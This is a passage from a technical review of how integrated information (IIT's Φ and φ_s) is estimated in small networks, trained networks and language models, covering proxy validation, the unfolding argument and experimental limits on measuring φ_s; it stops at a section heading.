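Sevenius Nilsen and colleagues regard agreement in small networks as a minimum requirement for any measure used to test IIT. Barrett and colleagues also want proxies validated on models before anyone interprets their behaviour in data. A proxy might fail for five units and still work for five million, since many statistical laws hold only for large numbers. But a researcher who relied on this would need a proof, because nobody can compute the exact value for five million units.

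A proxy that tracks Φ in small networks may track it less well in larger ones, partly because the mix of networks changes with size. In Sevenius Nilsen and colleagues' sample, as units were added, the share of fully reducible networks shrank and the share whose highest Φ was above 1 grew. The heuristics did worst on these high-Φ networks, so their correlations with Φ would probably be lower in larger networks of the same kind. The compression measure's correlation also fell, from 1.00 at three units to 0.77 at five, although three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

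The kind of network also matters. Sevenius Nilsen and colleagues, who used threshold units, found higher correlations between Φ and measures of differentiation than earlier work had found in networks of general logic gates. They think the type of unit is the likely reason. Trained networks differ from their random networks both in size and in having graded weights adjusted for a task.

*Optimizing Integrated Information with a Prior Guided Random Search Algorithm* (2022) estimates how the mean Φ of random transition tables changes as units are added. It computes Φ for only the first feasible state found for each table. This may be enough to estimate an average over many tables, but it is weak evidence about any particular one, and a random table has none of the structure of a trained network. Mayeux's warning about extrapolating from small networks also applies here.

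Even among networks of the same size, a proxy that correlates well with Φ overall can rank two particular networks in the wrong order. If the proxy and Φ, each suitably rescaled, follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.82, as for Φ* in the full sample, implies that the proxy would misorder about 19 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. With a correlation of 0.70, it would misorder about 25 per cent. In the test on five units, the compression measure misorders 31 of the 206 pairs with different mean Φ, and 15 of those involve the one badly misplaced network.

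Proxies are most likely to misrank two systems when their values of Φ are similar. Much of the correlation between a proxy and Φ comes from pairs with very different values, such as a densely looped network and one without loops. The overall correlation is therefore of little help in judging whether training raised a network's integration, since the values before and after training may be close. It would be more useful to know how often the proxy detects a change of a given size in networks of that kind.

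### The missing test of integral rank

No published study appears to compare integral rank with exact φ_s. Anyone who wants to use integral rank as a proxy needs that comparison, although Balduzzi did not need it for his own purposes.

The test would be feasible for networks of four or five units. Software by He and colleagues computes exact φ_s for networks of this size. Its results agree with known formulas for parity networks to within 10⁻¹⁵ and match seven values from an independent program to nine decimal places. The networks should consist of units like those in Marshall and colleagues' ring, because the equations for those units give both the transition table for φ_s and the derivatives for the Jacobian.

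A researcher would generate several thousand such networks, including one-way chains, rings and loosely connected modules, with random weights and a range of noise levels. They would compute φ_s and integral rank for every state of each network and compare the two rankings. They should report the results separately for each network size and type, and again for only the cases where φ_s is above zero. They should also report the share of pairs that integral rank puts in the wrong order, and the scores of trivial measures such as the number of connections. Otherwise integral rank could succeed in the same way that counting XOR gates does.

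Some disagreements between integral rank and φ_s are predictable. Lowering the slope of the response curve from 3 to 1 in the ring of four units makes the units noisier and reduces φ_s, computed with every unit off, from 0.339 to 0.186. Integral rank stays at 0.84 because it ignores scale. In networks where each unit copies one other, integral rank is zero whether the units form one ring or several separate ones, but φ_s is positive for the single ring if the noise is moderate. One-way influence causes the opposite error, making integral rank positive when φ_s is zero.

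Nobody can predict from these cases how well integral rank would do among networks with loops in both directions, varied weights and the same level of noise, where it has the best chance. Researchers could also test modified versions on the same networks with little extra work. One version could multiply integral rank by the overall size of the Jacobian, so that weak influences count for less. Another could average it over all states equally, as IIT does for its chance levels.

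## What has been measured in trained networks and language models

Researchers have applied several of these proxies to trained networks without first checking them against exact φ_s. They had to choose what counts as a unit, which states it can take and how long a time step lasts, and these choices differ greatly between studies.

### Joint effects between two layers

IIT assigns feed-forward networks zero integrated information. To track integration in these networks during training, *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) defines a new quantity, feed-forward integrated information. The units are the network's artificial neurons, and a unit's state is the interval, or bin, that its activation falls into. In one time step, the signal moves from one layer to the next.

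To compute it, they set every unit in a layer to a random value, independently of the others, and record how the next layer responds. Then

φ_feedforward = I(L₁; L₂) − Σ I(i; j)

The first term is the information that the whole first layer gives about the whole second layer, called effective information. The second term, which is subtracted, is the sum of the information that each sending unit i alone gives about each receiving unit j. If an output is the XOR of two on-off inputs, the inputs together give one bit about it and neither gives anything alone, so the result is +1 bit. If one input is copied to two outputs, the layer transmits one bit but that bit appears twice in the sum, so the result is −1 bit. A layer that does both scores zero, so repeated information can cancel out joint effects, as it can with whole-minus-sum φ.

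Mattsson and colleagues trained small networks on two tasks, with three runs of each. One was to identify iris flowers from four measurements, using layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The other was to recognise the digits 0 to 4 in images shrunk to 25 pixels, using layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. Effective information changed most while the training error was falling fastest, and was mostly flat once the networks began to overfit. The digit networks developed more φ_feedforward than the flower networks, which the researchers attribute to the digit task being harder.

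The networks also differed in size, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the wider layers. Sampling is another problem, because even with two bins per unit, 25 inputs have about 34 million joint states, and the researchers used 10 million random samples. Most input patterns would then appear at most once. A pattern that appears once seems to determine the output completely, which can push the first term too high. The researchers' convergence curves cover only layers of at most six units.

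This method intervenes on the units, a clear advantage over the studies of language models below, which only observe them. But it compares the whole layer with all its separate connections at once, without looking for the weakest cut. A positive value means only that some inputs have joint effects on the next layer.

### Transition tables built from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector of thousands of numbers for each token at each layer. *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* (Li, 2025) reduced these vectors to four on-off units, few enough for PyPhi to compute Φ as defined in IIT 3.0 and 4.0.

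The text came from theory-of-mind tests, which ask what a person in a story believes or means. Li took answers that human volunteers had written and other researchers had scored, and fed them into four open models: two sizes of LLaMA 3.1, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Li hypothesized that better answers would produce a higher Φ.

Li first replaced each answer token's vector with a weighted average of the question's vectors, giving more weight to the question tokens that resembled it most. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, then reduced each vector from 4,096 or 8,192 numbers to four. Li set each of the four to 1 if it was above its mean and to 0 otherwise. These four components were the units, with 16 joint states, and the time step was one token. Li built the transition table by counting how often each state followed each other state.

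Most answers were too short to fill such a table, so Li joined answers together, added paraphrases written by other language models, and searched series of about 50 to 1,000 tokens for the one that came closest to meeting IIT's assumptions. A series remained a candidate if a statistical test found no significant sign of memory. But a short series can pass that test because it has too few transitions for the test to detect memory.

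Li set three criteria. Φ had to be higher for better answers on more than 80 per cent of the questions in a task, the difference had to be statistically significant, and the IIT measures had to predict the scores better than a simple summary of the same vectors. This summary combined the first and last vectors of the series without reference to consciousness.

In the main analysis, no case met all three criteria. Four cases met the first two, all in deeper layers of the smaller LLaMA model, but in those cases the simple summary predicted the scores better than Φ did. Four models, four tasks, 13 layers and two versions of IIT gave up to 416 comparisons. If Φ had no relationship with the scores, about 20 of these would still fall below the usual significance threshold by chance.

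The last layer of Mixtral-8x7B met all three criteria on one task after Li shuffled the order of the vectors' dimensions as a control. Li calls this a tentative indication of consciousness, but it is hard to see how shuffling could have produced the result. If every vector's dimensions are reordered in the same way, principal component analysis gives the same components, except possibly for their signs, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 does not affect Φ. The difference between the shuffled and unshuffled results more likely comes from another part of the procedure, such as the random choice of answers.

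The negative result is also weak evidence about language models. All the volunteers were conscious whether they answered well or badly, and IIT does not predict that a person who gives a wrong answer about a story is less conscious. Li argues that better answers should involve more integration in the brain areas for understanding other people. Even if that is right, a model reading those answers need not show the same difference.

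### What the table leaves out

A table of token-to-token transitions is not the table IIT requires, although the two look alike, because the current vector does not produce the next one alone. The next vector also depends on the next word of the text, which comes from outside the system, and on earlier words.

A more serious problem than the missing inputs is that, for a fixed text, vectors at the same layer don't affect each other. The four models are transformers, so the vector for one token can influence later tokens only at higher layers. Changing the tenth word's vector at layer 20 would leave the eleventh word's vector at that layer unchanged. A table filled in by such interventions would have identical rows, and φ_s would be zero. The regularities in Li's table come from the text and from lower layers that affect both vectors.

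Researchers can easily intervene on an open model by changing its activations. He et al., for example, select attention heads, the parts of a transformer that collect information from earlier tokens, and replace their activations with those from a different input. They then check whether the output changes accordingly.

### Rewarding a model for intrinsic information

In the preprint *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) adopted Li's way of turning vectors into units, but applied it to text that a model generates and used the result to train the model. They first tried a reward based on Φ. Their computing resources limited them to three units, and this reward shortened the outputs less than training on correct answers alone did.

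They then dropped the integration requirement and kept intrinsic information, which measures how strongly the present state specifies its cause and its effect. They added the cause and effect values for each token, then summed the results over all tokens. Because this calculation involves no cut, the reward can increase without any increase in integration. For example, two units that never interact, each keeping its own state perfectly, have an intrinsic effect information of 2 ibits, although their φ_s is zero.

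In the main experiment, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek was trained on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers added to the reward for intrinsic information. The table gives the average output length in tokens and the share of correct answers on three tests: mathematics (MATH-500), number puzzles (Countdown) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Training | MATH-500 | Countdown | GPQA |
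|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,831; 89% | 1,189; 30% | 5,753; 17% |
| Correct answers only | 2,930; 90% | 2,283; 37% | 5,172; 40% |
| Lower entropy | 2,889; 92% | 3,123; 43% | 6,142; 38% |
| Intrinsic information, 4 units | 2,248; 89% | 1,078; 35% | 3,988; 23% |
| Intrinsic information, 5 units | 2,059; 89% | 1,068; 30% | 4,846; 23% |

Training with the new reward made outputs up to 31 per cent shorter than the original model's, and accuracy did not fall on any of the three tests. Training for low entropy, which makes a model's choice of words more predictable, did not shorten the outputs on any test, so predictability alone does not explain the shorter outputs. But training on correct answers alone raised accuracy on the science questions to 40 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the new reward. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, since each question has four options. When the researchers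 took the most common of five answers to each number puzzle, the original model got 58 per cent right and the two models trained with the new reward got 39 and 33 per cent.

The results also depended on how the researchers pooled the transitions. In preliminary tests on a smaller model, a separate transition table for each output shortened the text by about 60 per cent and reduced accuracy. One table for all outputs to the same prompt shortened it by about 30 per cent. One table for a whole batch of prompts made the text 5 per cent longer than training on accuracy alone. IIT gives no reason to prefer any of these ways of pooling, because a system's transition probabilities should not depend on which texts a researcher combines.

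Short texts can also score well for a reason unrelated to the model. If a text passes through each of the 16 states of four units once and then returns to the first, every state in the table has a single successor with probability 1. The text then gets the maximum intrinsic effect information, log₂ 16 = 4 ibits per token, regardless of the order of the states. A longer text would revisit the states, and the table would then include their other successors. This may be why separate tables for each output shortened the text most. It is probably not the whole explanation, since the reward sums the values of all tokens, which by itself favours longer texts.

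### The loop through generated tokens

When a language model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. This creates a feedback loop that is missing when the model processes a fixed text.

Miyanishi and Mitani (2024), in *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, apply a whole-minus-sum estimate using the loop in which an autoregressive model generates each token from those before it. They treat the text so far as the system's past, the next token as its present, and one token as the time step. They do not specify what the two parts of the system consist of.

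Researchers trained GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, for one pass through a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The training objective combined an estimate of integrated information with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The estimate was negative and rose as perplexity fell, with a fitted slope of −0.92.

This relationship follows partly from how the estimate is defined. Its first term is the uncertainty about the next token minus the uncertainty that remains once the earlier text is known, and the logarithm of perplexity measures that remaining uncertainty. If nothing else in the formula changed, the slope would be −1. Training also acted on both quantities at once. Miyanishi and Mitani argue that maximising the estimate should reduce perplexity because a large estimate is roughly equal to its first term. But if the whole carries 10 bits and the parts carry 5,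 the estimate is 5, only half the first term. The argument also requires a large estimate, and the values in their experiment were negative.

One proposed interpretation of the negative values is that GPT-2 lacks enough cause-effect power to behave like a conscious agent. A more ordinary explanation is that both parts carried much of the same information and the formula subtracted it twice. Such repetition is common in text because many different words in an article reveal its subject.

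Miyanishi and Mitani consider the loop superficial for two reasons. First, a generated token goes straight into the next input, whereas a brain state has to become speech or movement before it affects the surroundings. Second, the network and the procedure that picks tokens are separate components, and they argue that separating them disrupts neither. The second reason is less convincing under IIT, because a cut between the two components would make a difference by depriving the network of its next input.

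The loop still differs from recurrence among units. In a recurrent network, the same units act on one another at every step and can pass on their full state. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token returns at most 15.6 bits to the network. The model also stores and reuses the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, but later tokens never change them. A candidate system that included those vectors would therefore have a φ_s of zero. Researchers could exclude them and look for a complex among the remaining units, but none of these studies did. Proponents of IIT would look for a complex in the hardware instead.

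*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) notes that transformers allow several interpretations of time, so one token is not the only possible time step. It also uses one generation step, but its units are attention heads or, in a DeepSeek model, experts, which are subnetworks that each handle some of the tokens. It measures the synergy between pairs of these units that persists from one step to the next. Its values and Li's could differ for the same model and text even if both are correct.

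### Two groupings of the same activations

A small example shows how much the choice of units can matter. Suppose a network has four activations, where a is ±4, b is ±1, c is ±3 and d is ±2. At each token, a and c swap signs, while b and d keep theirs. All 16 combinations of signs are equally common in the data.

A researcher wants two units, so she averages the activations in pairs and counts a unit as on when its average is above zero. The activation with the larger magnitude in each pair determines the unit's state. If she groups a with b and c with d, the units match the signs of a and c, which swap at each step. If she groups a with c and b with d, the units match the signs of a and d. The next sign of a comes from c, which neither unit now reflects, and the sign of d stays the same.

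| Units and time step | Information in the whole | Sum over the parts | Whole-minus-sum φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d}, one token | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| {a, c} and {b, d}, one token | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| {a, b} and {c, d}, two tokens | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The two groupings still differ under the exact calculation, as the formulas of IIT 4.0 give a φ_s of 2 ibits from the first grouping's table and zero from the second's. In the second grouping, the first unit also appears to switch at random from one token to the next, although its state two tokens earlier predicts it perfectly. This dependence on the earlier state comes from discarding c and is absent when the network's full state is used.

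The third row uses the first grouping but includes only every second token. After two tokens the signs have returned to their starting values, so each unit seems to depend only on itself. Akbari and colleagues faced a similar choice and tried both single tokens and groups of tokens as states.

Principal component analysis replaces the choice of pairs with a rule that selects for variance, not causal influence. Reducing the example to two units would keep a and c, which vary most, and φ would be 2 bits. If c had a size of 2 and d a size of 3, it would keep a and d, and φ would be zero. Changing the sizes of units in this way need not affect what a network computes. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the input to every later unit unchanged. Li chose principal components partly because they preserve the overall structure of the data,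 and they are a reasonable way to summarise vectors. But the directions of greatest variance need not be the units with the highest φ_s, which IIT would select.

### The researchers' conclusions about consciousness

Most of these researchers do not claim to have found consciousness. Li states that even meeting all three criteria would not show that the sequence of vectors is conscious, and describes the network of four units as a hypothetical construct. Li also holds that a language model cannot experience what it generates, but leaves open whether future systems built on such models might. Miyanishi and Mitani hypothesize that a superintelligent transformer could have a high value and behave like a conscious agent while remaining unconscious.

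Akbari and colleagues say that the features they reward do not imply that the model is conscious. But in the same preprint, they call their measure "token-level consciousness" and attribute the shorter outputs to the model's increased consciousness of its current state. Their experiments support only the claim that the reward tends to shorten outputs.

In *Beyond the brain*, Escolà-Gascón, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025) combine estimates of Φ and complexity into an index, which they computed for 500 simulations of human brain activity and 1,921 runs of an artificial network. They say that the index does not measure subjective experience, but also that values above 10 correspond to a probability of more than 90 per cent that consciousness will emerge. The index is an odds ratio, and odds of 10 to 1 equal a probability of 91 per cent, so the threshold seems to be just a conversion from odds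 to probability. To support it, they would need to know how often systems that score above 10 are conscious, and they cannot learn that from the simulations or the artificial network.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on evaluating generative AI, describes the results of IIT-based methods on language models as negative or inconclusive. It recommends leaving proxies for consciousness to neuroscientists who study living beings.

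### Why training for a proxy weakens it

Suppose that 80 per cent of highly integrated networks score high on some proxy and only 10 per cent of other networks do. A high score then multiplies the odds that a network is highly integrated by eight. If developers start training networks for the score, and 80 per cent of the poorly integrated ones learn to score high without becoming more integrated, a high score is no longer evidence of integration, even though the formula hasn't changed.

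The reward used by Akbari and colleagues can rise during training without any rise in the quantity it is supposed to represent. The model's equations describe a feed-forward network for each token, and φ_s for that network is zero. Training adjusted some of the weights but added no connections from later layers to earlier ones, so φ_s stayed at zero.

Behavioural tests for consciousness face the same difficulty. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) discusses a test by Susan Schneider and Ed Turner that counts a compelling description of consciousness as some evidence that an AI system has it. The test requires that the system was not trained on such descriptions, because otherwise it could reproduce them. A system is less likely to score well by accident on a proxy computed from activations, but training that uses the proxy as a reward could raise the score directly.

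Optimisation would do less damage if a theorem limited how far the proxy could be from φ_s, but no such theorem exists for any of the measures here. Researchers could also keep a second measure out of the training objective and check whether it rises too, which would be useful as long as it did not share the first one's weaknesses. Two measures computed from the same thresholded components, for example, could both rise only because the text had become more predictable.

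## What experiments can establish about integrated information

More computing power and more data may not make φ_s measurable in large networks and brains, because some kinds of data contain no information about φ_s, and even complete data can leave its value in doubt.

### The unfolding argument

Scientists learn what people experience from what they say and do, which are outputs produced in response to inputs. In 2019, Doerig and colleagues argued that this makes IIT untestable. For any recurrent network, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs to the same inputs but has no integrated information. If the recurrent network reports seeing red, so does the feed-forward one. IIT attributes an experience only to the recurrent network, and neither network's report can show whether that is right.

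The feed-forward twin has a copy of the network's units for each time step, and each copy drives only the next one. He and his colleagues prove that this construction is exact even for noisy networks. A network of n units that runs for T steps needs a twin of n(T + 1) units, so four units running for ten steps need 44. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) adds that the replacement also works in reverse, since a recurrent network can imitate a feed-forward one. It concludes that the property IIT holds responsible for consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour.

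The twin is usually much larger than the original, but its size is not what matters. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) shows this with twins that have exactly as many states as the original and the same transitions between them. The pair of units that copy each other, with a φ_s of 2 ibits, has such a twin. If the two original units agree, nothing changes, and if they differ, they swap states. In the twin, unit A is on whenever the original units differ, and unit B stores the state of the first original unit. A always keeps its state, and B flips whenever A is on. The twin goes through its four states exactly as the original does, but B never affects A, so the twin's φ_s is zero.

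### Replies from defenders of IIT

Proponents of IIT had accepted the existence of such twins years earlier. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch write that a feed-forward system could behave just like a person for a limited time and pass the Turing test, yet would be a "perfect" zombie. They consider behaviour a good first guide to consciousness in people and other evolved organisms, but not in every machine. A defender of IIT can therefore test the theory on people, whose reports we have reason to trust, and disregard an unfolded twin's reports.

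In the preprint *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2026), Hoel objects that this reply protects the theory by an artificial restriction, and that nobody has said what separates a legitimate experiment on a person from the substitution of another system. Anyone who adopts the restriction must also stop using a language model's behaviour as evidence that it is conscious. According to *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), Kleiner has replied by challenging the assumptions behind the argument, as have Tsuchiya and colleagues.

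Whether a machine has a φ_s of zero depends on its wiring, which an experimenter can investigate by opening the machine. In the two-unit example, flipping B never changes A, whereas flipping either of the original units changes the other. The unfolding argument challenges the claim that φ_s goes together with experience, because opening the machine doesn't show whether its report of seeing red is true. The argument doesn't challenge the measurements themselves.

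### An argument against consciousness in language models

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the unfolding argument in *Falsification and consciousness*. They compare what a theory predicts from a system's inner workings with what scientists infer from its reports. Suppose we replace the system with another that gives the same reports. If the theory's predictions change in every case while the inferences stay the same, Kleiner and Hoel consider the theory refuted. If the predictions and inferences can never differ, no experiment could count against the theory, and they call it trivial. One trivial theory is that anything that acts conscious is conscious.

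Hoel applies this dilemma to a language model with fixed weights. A network with one very wide hidden layer can approximate the model's outputs as closely as anyone likes, and a lookup table can store that network's outputs, so all three give the same answers. The table's answers are the only thing about it that could support a claim that it is conscious, so only a trivial theory could imply that it is. A theory that implies the model is conscious but the table isn't must rely on something the table lacks, such as the model's many layers. But the model and the table give the same answers, so the same standard refutes the theory. Hoel concludes that no testable and informative theory can imply that the model is conscious, and therefore that it isn't.

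Theories based on computation face the same difficulty. Any computable function has a shortest program that computes it, although there is no general way to find it. Either a theory gives different predictions for this program and the one a system actually runs, even though their behaviour is identical, or it always gives the same prediction for both and so depends only on the function.

Hoel thinks this argument may not apply to people, because they learn continually. A fixed lookup table can't replace a system whose answers change with experience, unless the table's input includes the system's whole history. Language models work much like this, since each new prompt contains the conversation so far. Hoel leaves open whether a model could be conscious during training, when its weights change.

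The conclusion depends on the assumption, which Hoel states openly, that a testable, informative theory of consciousness exists. Without it, the conclusion is only that science has no informative theory under which these models are conscious, and they could still be conscious. The exception for learning is also less secure than it looks. A lookup table that kept its own log of past inputs would change its answers with experience. On Hoel's definitions, an internal log would make the table a learner, while an external one would be an additional input, so whether the table counts as a learner depends on where the system's boundary is drawn.

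### The price of evidence about a mechanism

In a preprint, He and colleagues ask what an experiment could show about φ_s, leaving aside whether IIT is true. They study networks of four and five on-off units, which are small enough to compute φ_s exactly and check every result. In each trial, an experimenter sets the network to a chosen state, lets it update and records some of the units.

Suppose the experimenter wants to establish that φ_s exceeds 0.5. Among all the networks for which this is false, one is the hardest to tell apart from the real network. The information distance, D*, is the average evidence per trial against that network when the experimenter chooses the best mix of interventions. It is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured in nats. If α is the highest acceptable probability of asserting a false claim, the experimenter needs on average at least

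log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and a D* of 0.001, for example, that is about 3,000 trials. He and colleagues also describe a test whose cost approaches this bound as α gets smaller, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the network beforehand. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

A recurrent network and a feed-forward chain make the unfolding argument exact. In the recurrent network, each of four units computes the parity of the other three, switching on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is the state of the same unit two steps later. The input affects the other three units in the first step, and all three affect unit 1 in the second. The input therefore enters the result three times, while every other unit's starting state enters twice and cancels out,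 so the output matches the input unless the units' errors flip it.

Each unit in the chain copies the one before it correctly about 70 per cent of the time, and the output is the state of unit 3 two steps after the input. In both the chain and the recurrent network, the output matches the input with probability 0.578, whatever state the other units start in. The recurrent network has a φ_s of 0.28 ibits and the chain has a φ_s of zero, but D* is zero for an experimenter who sees only the input and the output at this delay.

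Recording a single interior unit is enough to tell the two systems apart. With a sensor that errs in 10 per cent of trials, this gives expected odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. The match between the systems also depends on the delay before the output is read. If the experimenter reads the output after one step, with the chain's output moved to unit 2, the two systems' probabilities can differ by 48 percentage points. He and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone cannot decide between implementations, but other measurements can.

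However, the figure of 17 trials applies to deciding between two networks whose probabilities are all known. An experimenter who doesn't know the network has to rule out every network for which the claim is false, which usually takes thousands of trials and sometimes millions.

### When one unit goes unrecorded

Suppose the experimenter can set all four units of the parity network but record only three of them, one step later. Each recorded unit's next state depends only on the states the experimenter set and on that unit's own reliability, so the fourth unit's reliability does not affect the data. If the recorded units each work correctly 82 per cent of the time, networks with a φ_s anywhere from 0 to 1.13 ibits produce identical data. A valid 95 per cent interval must then be at least 1.02 ibits wide on average, however many trials are run. That is most of the possible range, since no four-unit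 system can have a φ_s above 1.21 ibits.

The figure of 1.13 depends on an exact tie between four equally reliable units and on PyPhi's rule for breaking it. With recorded reliabilities of 78, 80 and 83 per cent and no ties, the interval is still at least 0.30 ibits wide. This limit also applies to proxies, because any statistic computed from these one-step recordings has the same long-run value for all the networks, even though their φ_s differs.

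Waiting one more step helps because by then the hidden unit has influenced the recorded ones. He and colleagues simulated pairs of experiments in which only the hidden unit's reliability changed, from 85 to 55 per cent. This changes φ_s by 0.24. One-step recordings of three units never showed whether φ_s had risen or fallen. Two-step recordings showed the direction of change in all 256 pairs with a large budget, but in none with a quarter of that budget.

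If two units are hidden, longer recordings may not help. A unit's fidelity is 0 if it ignores its inputs and 1 if it computes their parity perfectly. In a parity network that starts from a known state, recordings of any length reveal only the product of the hidden units' fidelities, so they cannot distinguish fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 from fidelities of 0.50 and 0.64. Intervening just once to set one hidden unit removes this ambiguity. The problem does not arise in a trained network with open weights, because a researcher can read and set every unit, but recordings of a brain leave most neurons unobserved.

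### Why φ_s jumps

Even with complete recordings, the definition of φ_s causes a problem. φ_s is the total loss from the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection, so its value jumps if a slight change in the network shifts the minimum to a cut that severs a different number of connections.

In the parity network, a unit that loses any of its inputs is equally likely to be on or off. Suppose all four units work correctly 82.2 per cent of the time. Cutting one unit's three inputs causes a loss of 0.328 ibits, and separating all four units cuts 12 connections and causes a loss of 1.312 ibits. Both losses come to 0.109 per connection. The tie is resolved in favour of the larger loss, which the cap on φ_s reduces to 1.13. If one unit becomes less reliable by any amount, cutting that unit's inputs causes the smallest loss per connection, and φ_s falls to 0.33. A fall in reliability of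 0.0001 is enough to cause this drop, but it changes IIT's full cause-effect structure by only 0.02 per cent.

More data cannot settle such a case in practice. It would take more than 9 × 10²³ transitions to estimate φ_s to within 0.2 ibits, with a 5 per cent chance of failure, for both the network at the tie and one that differs from it only by the software's tolerance for recognising ties.

Four equally reliable units are an unlikely coincidence, but the jumps don't require one. He and colleagues give another parity network with different wiring and reliabilities of about 80, 89, 76 and 82 per cent. Two cuts compete:

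| Cut | Connections severed | Loss (ibits) | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs of unit 3 from the other units | 3 | 0.267 | 0.089 |
| A cut that disables units 1, 3 and 4 | 10 | 0.889 | 0.089 |

φ_s is about 0.27 if unit 3 becomes slightly less reliable and about 0.89 if it becomes slightly more reliable. The minimum partition is unique on each side of the boundary, so the jump does not depend on how ties are broken. The same kind of jump occurs when all 64 transition probabilities can vary independently.

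To find out how common jumps are, He and colleagues drew 400 random networks of four units with an S-shaped response curve, half with mostly excitatory connections and half with connections of both signs. From each state with a positive φ_s, they gradually changed all the weights and biases in two random directions. They found 849 jumps, 99 per cent of which changed φ_s by at least a quarter of the larger value. Most came from a switch between cuts. The other 129 came from a switch in the cause or effect state, and all but one took φ_s to or from zero.

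Among the excitatory networks, 26 per cent of paths had a jump within a distance of 1 from the starting network, compared with 44 per cent among the mixed ones. Changing each of the 20 parameters by about 0.22 moves a network that far. Most networks are therefore some way from a jump in any given direction, but crossing one doesn't take an unusual change. In a smaller scan of five-unit networks, the shares were 33 per cent for the excitatory networks and 48 per cent for the mixed ones.

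### A good model can still give the wrong φ_s

Experimenters who can't observe φ_s directly could fit a model to the recorded transitions and compute φ_s for the model. He and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions, generating transitions by intervention and fitting models of the correct mathematical form. They used 100 random networks of each kind and repeated the procedure 64 times for each sample size.

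The table gives the share of fits in which the result was wrong by more than 20 per cent. For comparison, it includes a simpler quantity, the total loss at the cut where that loss is smallest.

| Transitions | φ_s, excitatory | Smallest loss, excitatory | φ_s, mixed | Smallest loss, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16.4% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| 16,384 | 2.0% | 0% | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| 262,144 | 0.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

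With 262,144 transitions, the models' predictions differed from the true probabilities by a median of less than 0.00004 nats per transition, yet about 1 per cent of the models gave values of φ_s that were wrong by more than 20 per cent. More data reduces this error rate, but the quality of a model's fit does not show whether its φ_s is wrong. In one training run near a jump, the model's φ_s was temporarily more than twice the true value. Models of real systems would also rarely have exactly the right form.

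### What the jumps mean for proxies

A proxy that is a continuous function of the transition probabilities changes only slightly when they change slightly, so it cannot match φ_s on both sides of a jump. In the example with two competing cuts, φ_s is close to 0.267 on one side of the boundary and 0.889 on the other. Near the boundary, the proxy must therefore be wrong by about 0.31 ibits or more on at least one side. Rescaling the proxy or calibrating it on other networks doesn't remove this error if the conversion is also continuous.

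This applies to measures computed from the Jacobian at a fixed state, because in a network of smooth units the Jacobian changes smoothly with the weights. Integral rank does jump, but it does so where a row or column of the Jacobian becomes zero, not where one cut replaces another. Some measures for recordings also choose a cut by one score and report a different score, so they can jump too. To follow φ_s, they would have to jump at the same networks and by the right amounts.

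A continuous proxy could still rank a varied collection of networks fairly well. It is less suitable for following one network through training, because the weights change in small steps and φ_s could triple between two steps while the proxy hardly changed.

Someone who prefers the proxy could reply that φ_s is at fault, because a measure of integration should not triple when the network has barely changed. The comparison quantity in the table supports this view, since it is continuous across the parity networks and has fewer large errors in the fitted models. Proponents of IIT could answer that dividing by the number of connections keeps the search from favouring cuts around single units. They could also point out that the theory measures the amount of consciousness by Φ, not φ_s. But a fall in φ_s could leave another, overlapping set of units with the higher value, and so change which system's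 Φ counts.

### Claims that survive

No method can estimate φ_s accurately everywhere near a jump. An experimenter can still establish that φ_s is above some value, because a lower bound that holds on the low side of the jump also holds on the high side. At the tie between the four equally reliable units, estimates of φ_s from 65,536 transitions were wrong by 0.80 ibits on average. With the same number of transitions, He and colleagues used lower confidence bounds to certify a φ_s above 0.31 in all 256 simulated datasets. They did equally well when one unit was slightly less reliable. However, the bound may be far below the true value. At the tie, φ_s is 1.13, but a method that is also valid for nearby networks can't reliably certify more than 0.33.

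Higher values can be proved away from the jumps. For one wiring of the parity network, He and colleagues prove that φ_s exceeds 1.004 whenever all 64 probabilities of a correct response lie between about 0.830 and 0.837. An experimenter can apply the theorem by estimating every probability and checking that all the confidence intervals fall inside this range. If the true probabilities are at the centre of the range, about 7.5 million transitions give a 95 per cent chance of success.

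The other way is to test the claim directly. The experimenter finds the network with a φ_s of at most 1.004 that best fits the data, and compares its fit with that of a fixed average over all networks. Once the average fits 20 times better, the experimenter can assert the claim with at most a 5 per cent risk of error, and can check after every trial without increasing that risk. This took a median of 39,000 transitions. Most of the saving comes from the stronger assumption that each unit's reliability is the same in every state. When both methods use that assumption, the direct test needs 4 to 13 times fewer transitions.

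Near a jump, however, even a claim that is true by a wide margin can take many transitions to test. He and colleagues tested whether φ_s exceeds 0.5 for the network with two competing cuts. They moved the network closer to the boundary on its upper side, where φ_s stays near 0.9. Each halving of the distance roughly quadrupled the number of transitions needed. The median rose from 24,000 at the largest distance to 176 million at a distance 64 times smaller, while φ_s remained at least 0.389 above the threshold.

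### How far the small networks reach

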